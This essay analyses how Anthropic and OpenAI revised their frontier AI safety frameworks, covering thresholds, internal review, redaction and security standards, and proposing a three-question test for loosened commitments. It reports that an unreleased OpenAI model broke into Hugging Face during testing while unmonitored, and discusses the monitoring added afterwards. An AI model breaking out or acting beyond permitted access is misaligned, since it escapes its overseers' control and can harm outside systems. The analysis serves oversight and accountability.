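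METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the revision took effect. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote in November that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

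Soon after narrowing the threshold, Anthropic announced in a 10 November amendment to its prospectus that it had met it, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier Anthropic had said its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner adds that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

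In May, Anthropic made its biological threshold stricter in one way and looser in another. Version 3.0 covered a model that could significantly help a group such as a moderately resourced team with expert support to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Under the new wording, the weapon need only be about as destructive as COVID-19, but the model must also be able to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, at every stage from designing the weapon to spreading it. A model that gave such a team a great deal of help but still left one stage to a specialist could have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic said that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern", but did not say which models would now fall outside it.

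In version 3.0, Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would criticise each draft Risk Report. By version 3.4, it promised only to solicit comprehensive internal feedback and no longer said that the reviewers had to be separate from the authors.

Until July, Anthropic had to share fully unredacted reports with all regular-clearance staff. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest of those staff receive a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic explained that the company was growing and that some of the material was extremely sensitive. The change may be sensible because a leak could do harm, but it leaves fewer people able to notice that a report is wrong.

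Because Anthropic was free to revise its framework, it could clarify an ambiguous sentence about a threshold in April, but it could also change that threshold in July, while its models were approaching it.

### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI also learned from using its first framework. In February 2025, it said it had spent a year gathering insights from tests, experts and new research, and would use them to refine its thresholds and safeguards (OpenAI, 2025). It published version 2 of the framework that April.

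Sixteen months later, OpenAI said that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building and that most of the text still dated from December 2023. Constantin reports that two events prompted the rewrite. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face during testing, and another model, Astra, had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that threshold if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. OpenAI said the breach was not its only reason for tightening its practices, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

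The clearest fault was that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke out, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring for the reinforcement learning of its most capable models, and aims to raise an alert within half an hour of worrying activity. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed.

It is unclear when OpenAI first knew that its Preparedness Framework was out of date. In May 2026, when it published a separate framework for its legal duties, OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Writing the legal framework required staff to work out how the two fitted together, which gave them a good opportunity to notice that the older one was out of date. Less than three months later, OpenAI said publicly that the Preparedness Framework was out of date.

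OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the start of December 2026, more than three months after announcing the rewrite. It has instead published information about its practices. In September it set out guidelines for training models and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", as The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Those guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so that framework may not be the Preparedness Framework. In November, OpenAI said that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It also monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools.

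An annual review might have caught the fault sooner. OpenAI had promised one by April 2026, about three months before the breach. Even without an incident to prompt them, staff at that review could have asked which models the company monitored during testing and what would happen if it had underestimated one of them. They could also have reconsidered OpenAI's decision in version 2 to treat a model's abilities to act alone for long periods and to undermine safeguards as subjects for research instead of setting thresholds for them.

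They might not have asked, however. People who had misjudged a model would not have discovered their mistake by rereading the framework. A review would have been most likely to catch it by comparing the rules with how the company was actually testing, but a promise to review the text does not require that comparison.

An annual review would also have come too late to help with whatever OpenAI learned in July, since the next one would not have been due until April 2027. With a trigger for serious incidents, OpenAI would have had to start a review immediately. It had no such trigger, and although it started its rewrite about five weeks after the breach, it could have waited longer.

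### A test for any revision

Readers can't see a company's motives, but they can ask three questions about any commitment it has loosened.

A claim that a commitment was faulty is more credible if the developer recorded the fault before the commitment became a burden. A complaint from testers six months before a launch is much better evidence than one that first appears in the announcement of the change. Some faults become apparent only when a rule starts to constrain the developer, so a late record is a reason for suspicion, not proof. A company could also note a weakness in every rule it writes and use the notes as excuses later, so the record should describe a specific failure that someone could check.

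A company can change a rule and still serve the same aim. For example, it can test its models less often and still catch a dangerous one if the tests are better. But a company that replaces a requirement to contain a danger with a promise to report on it is pursuing a different aim, even if the reports are good.

If a developer loosens one safety commitment and adds another in exchange, the new one should place a real burden on the company and address the same danger. For instance, disclosing more about redactions does little to make up for raising the threshold for biological risk.

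A change that Anthropic made in May 2025, the month it first put its stronger security standard into effect, does badly on all three. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning employees capable of stealing a model, from the threats that the standard had to withstand. Previously it had excluded only insiders working for a state. Anthropic explained that the relevant dangers came mainly from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees could carry out a theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic pointed to no earlier record of the problem and listed no other change in that version.

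| Revision | Fault recorded before the rule became costly? | Same aim? | Anything tighter in exchange? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's testing interval, October 2024** | Partly; an internal report notes weak tests, but has no public date | Yes | New reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| **Anthropic's security standard, May 2025** | No public record | Only in part | No |
| **Anthropic's promise to pause, February 2026** | Yes, though the thresholds were already close | Only in part; containing the risk now depends on what others do | Risk Reports, the Roadmap and some outside review |
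| **Anthropic's research threshold, July 2026** | Partly; it had known since April that the wording was difficult | Yes, but fewer situations count | Disclosure of redactions, which is only loosely related |

The longer testing interval is the best of these changes. The withdrawn promise is the hardest to judge. Anthropic was open about the fault and gave a good deal in return, but this was mostly information about the risk, whereas the old promise was to keep the risk down.

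The same questions may soon apply to two more revisions. Anthropic warned in a filing on 2 November that it might rewrite its policy, and that it had once noticed an acceleration in its research only afterwards, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing that relays other outlets' reports. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised a report on where the company stands against the policy, in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Now that Anthropic has met the research threshold, a fault it had recorded by 10 November should count for more than one it discovers later.

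OpenAI's new framework will be easier to check in one respect, because the company has already described the monitoring it now considers necessary and its 20 percent overhead. Writing that OpenAI "will" do this monitoring would commit the company to it, while "may" would leave it free to stop when the overhead becomes inconvenient.
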